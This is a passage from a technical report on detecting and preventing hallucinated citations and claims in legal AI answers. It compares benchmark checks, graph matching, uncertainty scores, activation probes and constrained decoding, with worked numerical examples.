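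Demir and Canbaz report no human review of the labels beyond reading those 27 claims. Some labels are debatable. If an opinion never mentions an argument, a claim that the court "declined to address" it could be labeled not found, contradicted or even loosely true.

In a pilot for his own study, Verma asked a model to alter a passage so that its citation no longer supported it. Human reviewers found that the model often changed text unrelated to that citation, which made the test cases invalid, so he changed the citations by rule instead. PARCEL's claims stand alone, so they avoid this problem, but a model could still write a true claim when asked for a false one.

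*CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) shows how researchers can reduce these risks. The researchers used one family of models to write claims about US Supreme Court cases and another to check them, and the check removed 1,484 of 10,471 claims (14%). Two people then reviewed claims for the test set and still rejected about 10% of those they read. Finally, an attorney examined 50 claims and found no problems. The researchers tested GPT-4o, which belongs to neither family.

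*CaseFacts* also has a verdict that PARCEL lacks, "overruled", for claims that rest on a decision the court later abandoned. GPT-4o had to identify the relevant cases itself, and it chose the right verdict for 60% of claims from memory and 57% with web search. Those scores are not comparable with PARCEL's, but they show how much harder the task becomes when a system has to find the source as well as read it.

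PARCEL's supported claims may also be unusually easy to recognise. The seven models wrongly rejected only 2.2% of them on average, but when Verma tested models on citations written by judges, those models rejected between 4% and 44%. Some of the difference may arise because his models saw only the cited page when a citation gave a page number. But a model that writes a claim directly from an opinion probably stays close to the opinion's wording, while lawyers and judges often cite a case for a point that takes some inference. A checker that does well on PARCEL could therefore raise many more false alarms on a real brief.

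### Checking real Westlaw answers

In *Fact or Fiction?*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, Ma (2025) gave five models legal questions, each with an AI-generated answer and the sources the answer cited, and asked whether the answer contained a hallucination. Ma planted the hallucinations in one dataset and built the other from real answers by Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, one of the tools in the 2024 Stanford study.

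GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did significantly better than three versions of Llama, and Ma concludes that the larger models "can reliably serve as automated evaluators". She also reports that Westlaw's tool had improved but hallucinations kept recurring.

Princeton restricts access to the full thesis, and the public abstract gives no error rates. The abstract therefore does not show whether the models did as well on Westlaw's answers as on the planted errors, which a buyer would need to know.

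Other studies suggest that real answers are harder to check. RefChecker's false entailment rate of about 25% on real RAG answers about the GDPR was higher than any model's overall rate on PARCEL. But RefChecker used an older model and judged claims against retrieved passages instead of a complete document. No study in this report tests the same checker on both planted and natural errors and publishes both results.

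### Combining several models

For all but eight of PARCEL's claims, at least one of the seven models was right. Demir and Canbaz suggest that majority voting, or a second model that checks the first, could therefore reduce errors substantially. However, a user would not know which model was right about a given claim.

A majority vote of the seven models would gain little. At least four of them failed on 158 claims, so a strict majority would be right about 95.3% of the time, slightly less often than Gemini 3 Flash alone. Choosing the most common verdict instead could give the right answer on some of the claims where exactly four models failed, if their wrong answers were split between two verdicts, but accuracy still could not exceed 97.8%.

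Voting works best when models make different mistakes, and these models often made the same ones. If their errors had been independent, with each model keeping its own error rate for each type of claim, about 25 claims would have been misjudged by four or more models. The actual number was more than six times as high. The models may share legal knowledge from training, as in the traffic case, or the labels for some of these claims may be wrong.

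A stricter rule that drops Llama and flags any claim rejected by at least one of the other six models would do better on PARCEL. It would pass at most 27 of the roughly 2,550 unsupported claims (1.1%), compared with 3.5% for Gemini 3 Flash alone. Judging by the models' rounded scores, it would also flag at most roughly 5% of supported claims.

Enguehard and colleagues found that a similar rule worked best for contract answers. They combined three judges, marked a point as incorrect if any judge did, and otherwise followed the majority. The rule agreed with 85% of the lawyers' marks, compared with 82% for a single trained model.

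The strict rule would have greater drawbacks on real briefs. Six models that each reject 10% of sound citations could together flag from 10% to 60% of them, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. Each claim would also need six model calls, although a system could skip some by stopping at the first rejection.

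## Scoring an answer by matched names, relations or model uncertainty

Checking each claim takes at least one judgement per claim, and a long legal answer can contain 18 or more claims. Some checkers instead give the whole answer a single score and flag it if the score falls below a threshold. The score can come from comparing the answer with its source or from signs of model uncertainty.

### Text similarity

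BERTScore measures how similar two texts are. It turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context, so words used in similar ways get similar vectors. It then pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities.

Suppose a ten-word sentence in a lease states what the tenant must pay, and a model repeats it with "landlord" in place of "tenant". The other nine words match perfectly. The two nouns appear in much the same contexts, so their vectors are close. If their similarity is 0.8, the average is (9 × 1 + 0.8) ÷ 10, or 0.98, although the answer now charges the wrong party. (A real score would differ slightly, because changing one word also changes its neighbours' vectors.)

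*HalluGraph* (Noël, Sedou and colleagues, 2025) reports that BERTScore did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.60 on questions about contracts and 0.54 on questions about court decisions.

### Matching names and relations

HalluGraph, a proposed method, compares the entities and relations in an answer with those in its source documents. Software first extracts the entities, such as people, organisations, dates and legal provisions. A small language model then lists the relations between them as triples of subject, relation and object, for example "Tenant / pays rent to / Landlord". The system does this for the source documents, the user's question and the answer. Each list forms a knowledge graph, in which the entities are points and the relations are arrows.

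Entity Grounding (EG) is the share of the answer's entities that also appear in the source or the question:

EG = matched entities in the answer ÷ all entities in the answer

A match requires the same type of entity and the same text after normalisation. Relation Preservation (RP) is the equivalent share for relations:

RP = matched relations in the answer ÷ all relations in the answer

A relation matches if the source or the question has an arrow between the same two entities, in the same direction and with a compatible label. If the program extracts no relations from the answer, it leaves RP out.

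The combined score is a weighted average, α × EG + (1 − α) × RP. Noël and colleagues tuned α on their data and typically got about 0.7, because names separated good answers from bad ones better than relations did.

The table applies the formula to a lease under which the tenant pays rent to the landlord, Westfield Properties.

| Answer | EG | RP | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant pays rent to the landlord | 1 | 1 | 1 |
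| The landlord pays rent to the tenant | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| The tenant pays rent to Parkview Realty, which the lease never mentions | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Four relations between parties in the lease, one of them reversed | 1 | 0.75 | 0.925 |
| A correct answer naming five entities, one of which the program failed to extract from the lease | 0.8 | 1 at best | 0.86 at best |

The second answer reverses who pays whom, so it is completely wrong, but it still scores 0.7 because both names are in the lease. A threshold of 0.7 would accept it. A threshold of 0.9 would reject it but still accept the fourth answer, which gets one of four obligations backwards. No threshold can reject the fourth answer and accept the fifth, because the fifth is correct but has a lower score.

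The more relations an answer contains, the less one wrong relation lowers its score. If every name matches and one of *n* relations is wrong, the score is 1 − 0.3/*n*, or 0.983 for an answer with 18 relations. In the counts Das and colleagues published for their eight legal RAG systems, 61% of the answers with any hallucinated claim had exactly one.

A user can avoid the averaging by reading the list of unmatched entities and relations instead of the total. HalluGraph produces this list for every answer, which also makes its flags useful as audit records. For the fourth answer, the list would contain one item, the reversed obligation.

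### How HalluGraph performed

Noël and colleagues built their legal test from 25 commercial leases and 25 appeal court opinions, with 550 questions and answers for each type of document. They made a false version of each correct answer, either by replacing an entity, such as "Westfield Properties LLC" with "Parkview Realty Inc.", or by adding a logical contradiction, such as a calculation that did not add up.

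| Test | HalluGraph AUC | Entailment model AUC | BERTScore AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about contracts | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Questions about court decisions | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

HalluGraph barely beat the entailment model on contracts but had a much larger lead on court decisions. The entailment model was BART-MNLI, which is far older and smaller than the models Demir and Canbaz tested on New York opinions, so the comparison does not show that matching graphs works better than asking a current model whether the source supports the answer.

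The artificial errors also suit the method. A substituted company name is missing from the source, so EG falls, and any relation involving that name usually fails too. EG alone had an AUC of 0.87 and RP alone had 0.65. Combining them gave 0.89, only 0.02 more than EG alone. A test made mostly of reversed obligations would depend on RP, the weaker of the two.

The name swaps in PARCEL would be harder to catch because Demir and Canbaz took each replacement name from the same opinion. Every name in the altered claim still appears in the source, so EG stays at 1.

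HalluGraph also needs enough text to build a graph. On TruthfulQA, a general test whose texts averaged 85 words and about six entities, its AUC was 0.42, worse than guessing. More than 70% of the items produced an empty or almost empty graph. Complicated wording also lowers the AUC, even in long documents. On a set of contracts with convoluted clauses, it fell from 0.94 to about 0.85 because the program sometimes missed entities and gave correct answers low scores.

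### Why a full match does not prove an answer is grounded

Noël and colleagues state in a proposition that EG and RP both equal 1 if the answer's graph fits entirely inside the combined graph of the source and the question, with all labels preserved. They conclude that such an answer is "provably grounded".

The proposition holds only if the labels include names as well as types, but the definition uses only types, such as "organisation" or "date". In the lease example, the tenant and the landlord both have the type "party", so the graph of the reversed answer fits inside the source graph if the tenant and landlord swap places. This preserves all the labels, yet RP is 0.

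Even then, it describes only the graphs, which can leave out part of what the text means. Suppose a lease states that the tenant may not sublet the premises, and the program records "Tenant / sublet / premises". An answer stating that the tenant may sublet could produce the same triple and get a perfect score. A triple can also lose a condition, as in the earlier example of the admissible confession. If the program misses a false statement in the answer, that statement can't lower the score.

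Including the question in the reference graph creates another gap. For example, the trick question about Justice Ginsburg's dissent contains the false relation "Ginsburg / dissented in / *Obergefell*", so an answer that repeated it would match the question and count as supported. Leaving the question's relations out of the reference graph would close this gap.

A wrong citation can pass in a similar way. Noël and colleagues describe EG as a strict citation check because it confirms that the parties, the reporter citation and the year all appear in the retrieved documents. But EG looks for each item separately, so if the documents mention two cases, an answer could combine the name of one with the volume and page of the other and still pass. To catch the error, the check would need a relation linking the case name to its volume and page.

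### Uncertainty in the next word

Other scores are based on signs of model uncertainty and need no source. This makes them useful when nobody has the document that would show whether the answer is correct.

One sign of model uncertainty is token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For probabilities *p*, the entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, in bits. It is 0 if the model gives one volume number a probability of 1, and 3 bits if it gives eight numbers a probability of 1/8 each. An invented citation to an obscure case should therefore often have high entropy where the numbers begin.

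Entropy also rises when only the wording is uncertain. After "the court", the model might assign equal probability to "held", "ruled", "found" and "concluded". That gives 2 bits of entropy, although all four words may lead to the same account of what the court decided.

A program can reduce this noise by measuring entropy only over the words that matter. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) studies cases where a model must choose between an old and a new version of a statute, and averages the entropy over the names of laws and expressions about when they apply. *CoCoLex* (2025) instead uses entropy during writing to decide how much the model should copy from its source.

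If a question has a fixed set of answers, the probability of each answer can serve as a score. Demir's CaseHOLD test also included four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The probability of "none of these" distinguished items that lacked the correct holding from items that included it, with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.89.

The results still depended on the threshold for choosing "none of these". Perplexity's pplx-decider, the model with the highest AUC, recognised only 43.5% of the missing holdings when it chose the most probable option, and wrongly rejected 1.8% of the items that had a correct holding. Lowering the threshold raised these figures to 57.7% and 4.2%.

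### Asking the same question several times

Many commercial models do not provide token probabilities, but anyone can ask them the same question repeatedly. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, samples several answers and checks whether they agree. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) explains the premise that a model can reproduce a fact it has learned, while an invented one tends to change from sample to sample. SelfCheckGPT scores whole sentences, so it can't show which words in a sentence are wrong. It can compare answers in several ways, and *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) uses the one based on entailment because it works better than the others.

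*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on legal questions. The researchers rewrote 100 posts from a Reddit legal advice forum as short scenarios and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to answer the question, cite a law and summarise it. They sampled each model ten times per scenario and city, and kept the most frequent answer. Two lawyers then compared the 900 summaries with the actual laws.

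Curran and colleagues found that the more often a model repeated its most common answer, the less likely that answer was to contain a hallucination, a correlation they describe as strong. They counted answers as the same only if every word matched, so harmless rewording counted as disagreement. Comparing answers by meaning might have given a clearer signal. The correlation also does not show how many hallucinations a given repetition cutoff would catch.

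The errors vary in seriousness. One answer correctly stated that a California landlord has 21 days to return a deposit, but cited subsection (g)(1) of the statute instead of (h)(1). Another said that a New South Wales provision allows a court to order the arrest of someone who misses a hearing, but the provision is about offenders who apply to the Supreme Court after losing parole.

But a model's answers can disagree without any of them being a hallucination. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 hard questions based on real cases, each asking which of two parties should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes changed their answer when asked the same question again, even at a temperature of 0, which should make a model as predictable as possible. Lawyers might disagree about such questions too. A checker based on repeated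 sampling would flag these answers even if each cited real law and described it accurately.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. A program puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, so "21 days" and "three weeks" count as one answer. It then calculates the entropy of the groups. *HalluScan* (2026) uses the share of samples in a group as that group's probability. Dividing by the highest possible entropy gives a score from 0 to 1. Another version adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in each group.

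Suppose a user asks a model ten times how long a California landlord has to return a deposit. Seven answers give 21 days, two give 30 days and one gives 14 days. The entropy of these answers is −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or 1.16 bits. The maximum for ten samples is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so the normalised score is 0.35.

| Ten sampled answers | Entropy | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
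| All say 21 days (correct) | 0 bits | 0 |
| Seven say 21 days, two say 30, one says 14 | 1.16 bits | 0.35 |
| All different | 3.32 bits | 1 |
| All say 30 days (wrong) | 0 bits | 0 |

The first and last rows have the same score, although only the first is correct. Semantic entropy measures whether the model answers consistently, so it can't distinguish a correct answer from a mistake the model repeats.

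It also takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes up to 90 entailment judgements. The study's method of estimating entropy needed 41% fewer sampled answers on average for the same performance. Long answers multiply the computation, because a program has to test each claim separately to find the doubtful one.

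### Reading the model's internal activations

Each layer of a model turns every token of text into a long list of numbers, called hidden states or activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from these activations whether the text is false. It doesn't require sampling extra answers from the model. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), an early example, predicted semantic entropy from the activations of a single answer.

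In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations. Their training prompts included questions about landmark court cases and requests for references. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each entity in the models' answers as supported or not. The probe multiplies each number in a token's activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the token is part of an invented entity. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens, because the error may be only in the last digits of a date.

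The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024. The stronger probe also trains small additions to the model itself.

| Method | AUC, long factual answers | Recall at a 10% false positive rate, long answers | AUC, short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Stronger probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

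Even the stronger probe missed more than a quarter of the invented entities in long answers while wrongly flagging one real entity in ten. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use. Some of the measured errors may come from wrong labels. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

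Like EG, probes for entities can miss false statements about real people and real cases. An answer that names the right judge and the right case but reverses the ruling contains no invented entity. The probes sometimes flagged longer false phrases too, although the researchers did not design them to do so. In one legal answer, a probe flagged "at his residence in San Diego", an invented location.

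*Detection Without Correction* (2026), by contrast, found that scores based on the model's output confidence had a higher AUC than probes in every model it tested with more than 410 million parameters. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Obeso and colleagues' own results also vary by model and task. On short trivia answers from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy (0.94) beat the simple probe (0.92). According to *Detection Without Correction*, the main advantage of a probe is that it can give a warning before the model writes its first word.

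A law firm usually can't see a commercial model's activations, but it can pass the finished answer through an open model and probe that model's activations instead. When Obeso and colleagues applied probes from one model to text written by another, the AUC typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses the same approach to check answers against retrieved documents. Its longest test input was about two thirds of a 4,096-token limit, so the results don't show whether the method works on a full court opinion.

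### A legal test of activations

*Peeking Inside LLMs* (Santra, Datta and Ghosh, 2026) tested probes on two legal prediction tasks. In one, three small open models read cases from the Supreme Court of India and predicted whether the court accepted or rejected the appeal. In the other, the models predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The probe, a small neural network, used the activations for the first word of each answer to classify the prediction as correct or incorrect.

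Llama 3.1 8B predicted only 54.8% of the Indian appeals correctly. Withholding the predictions that the best detector flagged as wrong raised accuracy to 84.5% on the rest, but the system then answered only 43% of the cases. The detector flagged 85% of the wrong predictions and 34% of the correct ones.

The AUC overstated how well this detector worked. It was 0.95 on held-out cases from the training collection, but the detector correctly judged only 75% of the predictions on the separate test cases. A detector for Qwen2.5 7B had an AUC of 0.75 on the Indian cases, but at its standard cutoff it withheld fewer than 6% of that model's wrong predictions.

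These detectors may have learned to predict the court's decision rather than to recognise the model's uncertainty. Each task has only two possible answers, so a detector could predict the decision from the activations and compare its prediction with the model's. A detector that works this way would not help to find an invented case in a brief. Santra and colleagues tested only these yes-or-no tasks, and their method needs access to the model's activations.

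### Combining scores without multiplying false alarms

No single score works best everywhere, so a checker might calculate several and flag an answer if any of them looks suspicious. This creates more false alarms. If four independent scores each wrongly flag 10% of sound answers, the checker will wrongly flag 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, of them.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, use a statistical method to limit this (the second author is not the Magesh of the Stanford study). The method starts with a calibration set of questions that the model is known to answer correctly. For each score, it counts how many calibration questions look at least as suspicious as the new one, and calculates a p-value:

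p = (1 + number at least as suspicious) ÷ (1 + size of the calibration set)

With 999 calibration questions, four of which look at least as suspicious, p is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.005. The method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its limit. For four scores and a target of 10% false alarms, the limits are about 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048, leaving out a small safety margin. The method flags the question if any p-value is at or below its limit, so a smallest p-value of 0.005 is enough in this example.

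Li and colleagues tested the method on four open models, using trivia questions and questions about short passages. They adjusted the limits to keep false alarms at 10%. The combined method detected 82% to 91% of the trivia questions that led to hallucinations, and 57% to 71% of the passage questions that did. It was more dependable than the single scores, though it did not always beat the best of them. One score, based on how many words the sampled answers share, detected 30% to 73%, depending on the model and the questions.

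The method limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many hallucinations it will catch. The limit on false alarms depends on new questions resembling the calibration questions, so a legal checker would need a large set of legal questions with known answers. The researchers usually used 1,000 calibration questions, which they acknowledge is too few for a strong guarantee.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

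All uncertainty-based methods have trouble detecting mistakes that a model makes consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated these mistakes from ordinary ones. They sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. They then tested how well different methods tell each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the AUC for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

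| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy did no better than guessing on repeated errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 16 times scores as completely certain. The probe did better but still lost much of its accuracy. Larger models may not solve the problem. Across nine models from the Llama and Qwen families, errors that varied became much rarer with model size, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

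Tan and colleagues did not test legal questions, but models could repeat many legal errors across samples. For example, a model could treat the overruled undue burden test as current law in every sample. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* suggests that models may also commit too readily to the most familiar version of a statute. Retrieval can make errors more consistent too, since ten samples may contain the same mistake if the search returns the same irrelevant document each time.

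A second model can help detect errors if it makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. But models shared errors on PARCEL, which suggests that their mistakes are less independent on legal questions. Agreement between models can't reveal a false belief they share about the law, so a checker has to compare the answer with the legal source.

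## Restricting what the model can write

Constrained decoding tries to prevent errors while the model is writing, instead of finding them afterwards. It uses hard constraints, which make some tokens impossible to produce, or soft constraints, which only make them less likely.

### Removing tokens that break a rule

With a hard constraint, the software checks possible tokens against a rule before picking each one. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*. The software adds each token in the vocabulary separately to the text so far and tests whether the result still satisfies the rule. It sets the probability of every token that fails to zero, then picks one of the rest.

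For citations, the rule can be a list of real cases stored as a prefix tree, in which entries that begin the same way share a branch until they differ. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) explains how such a tree stops a model from generating identifiers for items outside a collection.

Suppose a system can cite only three cases: *In re Dyer* (on civil contempt), *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* (on warnings to investors), and *Park v. Kim* (on a lawyer's invented citation). The table treats each phrase as one token, although a real model would split most of them into several.

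| Citation so far | What the tree allows next |
|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | "In re" or "Park v. Kim" |
| In re | "Dyer" or "Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation" |
| In re Dyer | "322 F.3d 1178" |
| In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation | "7 F.3d 357" |
| Park v. Kim | "91 F.4th 610" |
| Any complete citation | The end of the citation |

The model can't write *Matter of Bourguignon*, the invented case in *Park v. Kim*, because no branch begins with "Matter". It also can't give *Dyer* the casino case's volume and page, an error that HalluGraph's entity check could miss. When a citation is complete, the software forces the model to end it. *GRAFT* (2026), a system that finds scientific papers by generating their identifiers, does the same.

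Suppose a user asks how clear a court order must be before a judge can hold someone in contempt. The model has written "In re" and gives a probability of 0.6 to "Grand Jury", 0.3 to the casino case and 0.1 to *Dyer*. The tree has no "Grand Jury" branch, so the software removes that option and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.4. The casino case now has a probability of 0.75 and *Dyer* has 0.25. The constraint prevents an invented citation, but the model is now most likely to cite the casino case, which is real but has nothing to do with contempt.

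The tree could include an option such as "no authority found", but the model might not use it, just as models in Demir's CaseHOLD test often failed to choose "none of these".

### What a hard rule guarantees

*ChopChop* (2025), a framework for programming such rules, defines constrained decoding as sound if every text it produces satisfies the rule, and complete if it can produce every text that does. With a tree of citations, soundness means that the model can't cite a case outside the list, even a real one, and completeness means that it can cite every case on the list. CourtListener had no match for about 10% of the citations that Liu and colleagues took from federal appeals briefs. A model restricted to a tree built from CourtListener's index couldn't write those citations and would have to write something else.

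The software must also detect when a citation begins, because the rest of a brief is ordinary prose. Maninger and colleagues use certain text to turn their rules on and other text to turn them off. A legal system could require the model to write a marker before each citation, but if the model named a case without the marker, the tree would not restrict that citation. Maninger and colleagues found that models exploited even minor loopholes in their rules.

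Their experiment tested a hard rule on models writing code that calls online services, each of which publishes a list of valid addresses and settings. An invented address is much like an invented reporter citation. Without constraints, the open models that could complete the task invented 31% of the addresses on average. With constraints, they invented none, and every model that the researchers could constrain wrote correct code more often on the main test. Even with constraints, only 28% of the code was correct on average when the model had to choose the address, and 57% when the prompt supplied it. Most of the remaining errors were valid requests that did the wrong thing or code that did not run.

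Incomplete rules give weaker results. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) built rules from the documentation of Python libraries, which often leaves out details, and tested them with three small models on three sets of programming tasks. The share of answers with invented library features fell in six of the nine comparisons and rose in the other three. The share of correct programs fell in six of the nine. In one example, the rules replaced an invented chart setting with real ones, but the program still did not do what the user had asked.

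Some products described as "constrained" use a different method. *Falkor-IRAC* (Bose, 2026) calls an Indian legal AI system "graph-constrained", but the system lets the model write freely and then rejects finished answers that fail a check.

### Generating only text from real cases

*LEGALSEARCHLM* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2025) applied a hard constraint to the full text of about 1.2 million Korean criminal cases. The system was built to find similar cases, not to answer legal questions. Given the facts of a case, the model generates short statements of the legally relevant facts, and the system returns the cases that contain those statements.

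A prefix tree of every passage in so many cases would be very large, so the system uses an FM-index, a compressed index that quickly finds which tokens follow a given string anywhere in the collection. From the second token onwards, the model can choose only from those tokens. The system uses beam search, which develops several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones.

The first token determines which passages the model can still reach. If the model starts with a date or a place, it can only continue with passages that contain that date or place, and these passages are usually irrelevant. Kim and colleagues therefore trained the model on statements that begin with a legally important word.

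On average, 68% of the system's top five results were relevant, compared with 51% for BM25 keyword search and 62% for the best of the other methods in the main comparison. A case counted as relevant if it involved the same offence under the same provision. For example, Korean law treats defamation by disclosing facts and defamation by false allegations as separate offences. On a stricter test that also compared details such as the severity of the crime, the system scored 35% and BM25 scored 34%.

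About a third of the results on the main test were therefore real cases about the wrong offence. The constraint guarantees only that each statement appears somewhere in the collection. A system that used it to write answers could combine sentences from two different cases into a conclusion that neither court reached.

### Amplifying what the source changes

Context-aware decoding (CAD), a soft method from 2023, runs the model twice at each step, once with the retrieved source and once without it. It then strengthens the tokens that the source made more likely. The formula uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

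new logit = (1 + α) × logit with the source − α × logit without the source

The user chooses α, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose a model is answering the question about abortion regulations and has retrieved *Dobbs*, which replaced the undue burden test with rational-basis review. The table shows made-up probabilities for the next word, with α set to 0.5.

| Next word | With *Dobbs* | Without it | After CAD |
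|---|---|---|---|
| undue | 50% | 80% | 30.5% |
| rational | 40% | 10% | 61.8% |
| strict | 10% | 10% | 7.7% |

With ordinary decoding, "undue" is still the most likely word even though *Dobbs* is in the prompt. CAD ranks "rational" above "undue" because including the source made "rational" four times as likely.

The same calculation can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If the model already gives the correct answer a high probability without the source, adding the source hardly changes that probability, so a less likely word can end up with a higher score. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) gives an example in which the passage states that the US hockey team won Olympic gold in 1960 and 1980. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 1960 with ordinary decoding, but with CAD it replied that the passage did not provide the answer.

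Lee and colleagues tested context-aware decoding (CAD) on six open models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. CAD raised the average score by 7.8 points when the passage contradicted what the model had memorised, but lowered it by 2.1 points on ordinary passages. In law, a decision that overrules a famous precedent resembles the contradicting passages, while one that restates settled law resembles the ordinary ones.

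Their own method makes two separate comparisons. One replaces the instruction to use the passage with an instruction to ignore it, and the other replaces the passage with an unrelated one. The method raised scores by 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 points on ordinary ones, but took about three times as long as ordinary decoding. It also had the best average score on Qwen3-32B, a larger model. When the passage did not contain the answer and the prompt told the six models to reply "unknown", they did so 50% of the time, up from 44%. The tests used general questions with short answers, so they don't show how the method would perform on a legal memo.

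### Mixing in a copy of the source

*CoCoLex*, which the previous section mentioned for its use of entropy, encourages a model to copy from the source. The software first stores the model's hidden state at each token of the source, together with the token that comes next. While the model writes, the software compares its current hidden state with the stored ones. The closer a stored state is, the more weight the software gives to the token that followed it. These weights form a second set of probabilities, which the software mixes with the model's own:

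p = λ × p(model) + (1 − λ) × p(copy)

The weight λ depends on the model's confidence:

λ = exp(−H ÷ log |V|)

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, and |V| is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Dividing H by log |V|, the highest possible entropy, gives a number from 0 to 1. λ, the weight on the model's own probabilities, therefore ranges from exp(−1), or about 0.37, when every token is equally likely, to 1 when the model is certain.

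In the published tests, the software also averaged λ with its recent values and kept it between 0.2 and 0.8. The lower limit has no effect, because the formula never goes below 0.37. The upper limit gives copying at least 20% of the weight.

Suppose a model with 32,768 tokens in its vocabulary has written "In re Dyer," and splits its probability equally among eight volume numbers. Its entropy is 3 bits out of a possible 15, so λ is exp(−0.2), or 0.82, which the upper limit reduces to 0.8. (This ignores the averaging with earlier values.) The retrieved source contains the correct citation and also cites the casino case.

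| Next token | Model | Copy | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 (correct) | 12.5% | 90% | 28% |
| 7 (the casino case) | 12.5% | 10% | 12% |
| Each of six other numbers | 12.5% | 0% | 10% |

The correct number is now the most likely, so software that always picks the most likely token, as *CoCoLex* did in its tests, will write it. Software that picks at random according to the probabilities would still write a wrong number 72% of the time. The six numbers that do not appear in the source are still possible, whereas a hard constraint would give them a probability of zero.

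The example also shows that λ falls slowly. The model's own probabilities were split among eight numbers but still received 80% of the weight. For λ to fall to 0.5, about 1,350 tokens would have to be equally likely.

*CoCoLex* therefore does little to correct confident mistakes. When λ is 0.8, copying can add at most 0.2 to a token's probability, so it can overturn a wrong token only if the model's probability for that token is less than 25 percentage points above its probability for the right one. In the *Dobbs* example, "undue" was 10 points more probable than "rational", so copying could correct the mistake. If the model gave "undue" 80% and "rational" 10% even with the source, the mixture would give "undue" 64% and "rational" at most 28%.

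### How CoCoLex performed

The researchers tested *CoCoLex* on five legal datasets with two models of about seven billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Saul 7B. Saul is a version of Mistral with extra legal training. They used AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well one text supports another, to score each answer's correctness against a reference answer and its faithfulness against the retrieved passages. The table shows Mistral's scores out of 100.

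| Dataset | Correctness: ordinary | CAD | CoCoLex | Faithfulness: ordinary | CAD | CoCoLex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts (CUAD) | 68.2 | 69.6 | 71.1 | 76.3 | 79.6 | 81.0 |
| Australian law (OALQA) | 41.4 | 42.9 | 49.8 | 59.9 | 59.0 | 60.9 |
| Abu Dhabi financial rules (ObliQA) | 73.4 | 71.1 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 89.7 | 96.0 |
| European human rights cases (AQuAECHR) | 52.8 | 49.2 | 60.1 | 89.7 | 89.3 | 92.3 |
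| US court opinions (CLERC) | 42.4 | 35.0 | 58.1 | 74.0 | 66.4 | 79.5 |

*CoCoLex* beat ordinary decoding on correctness and faithfulness for every dataset. The gains were even larger with Saul, at 11 to 21 points for correctness and 6 to 12 for faithfulness. CAD improved Mistral's results on contracts, where answers averaged 31 words, but lowered both scores on the three datasets with the longest answers.

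These scores favour copying, because an answer that repeats the passages will usually agree with them, and the reference answers for CUAD and ObliQA are extracts from the documents. AlignScore also does not count hallucinations, so an increase from 74 to 79.5 does not mean that 5.5% fewer claims were false.

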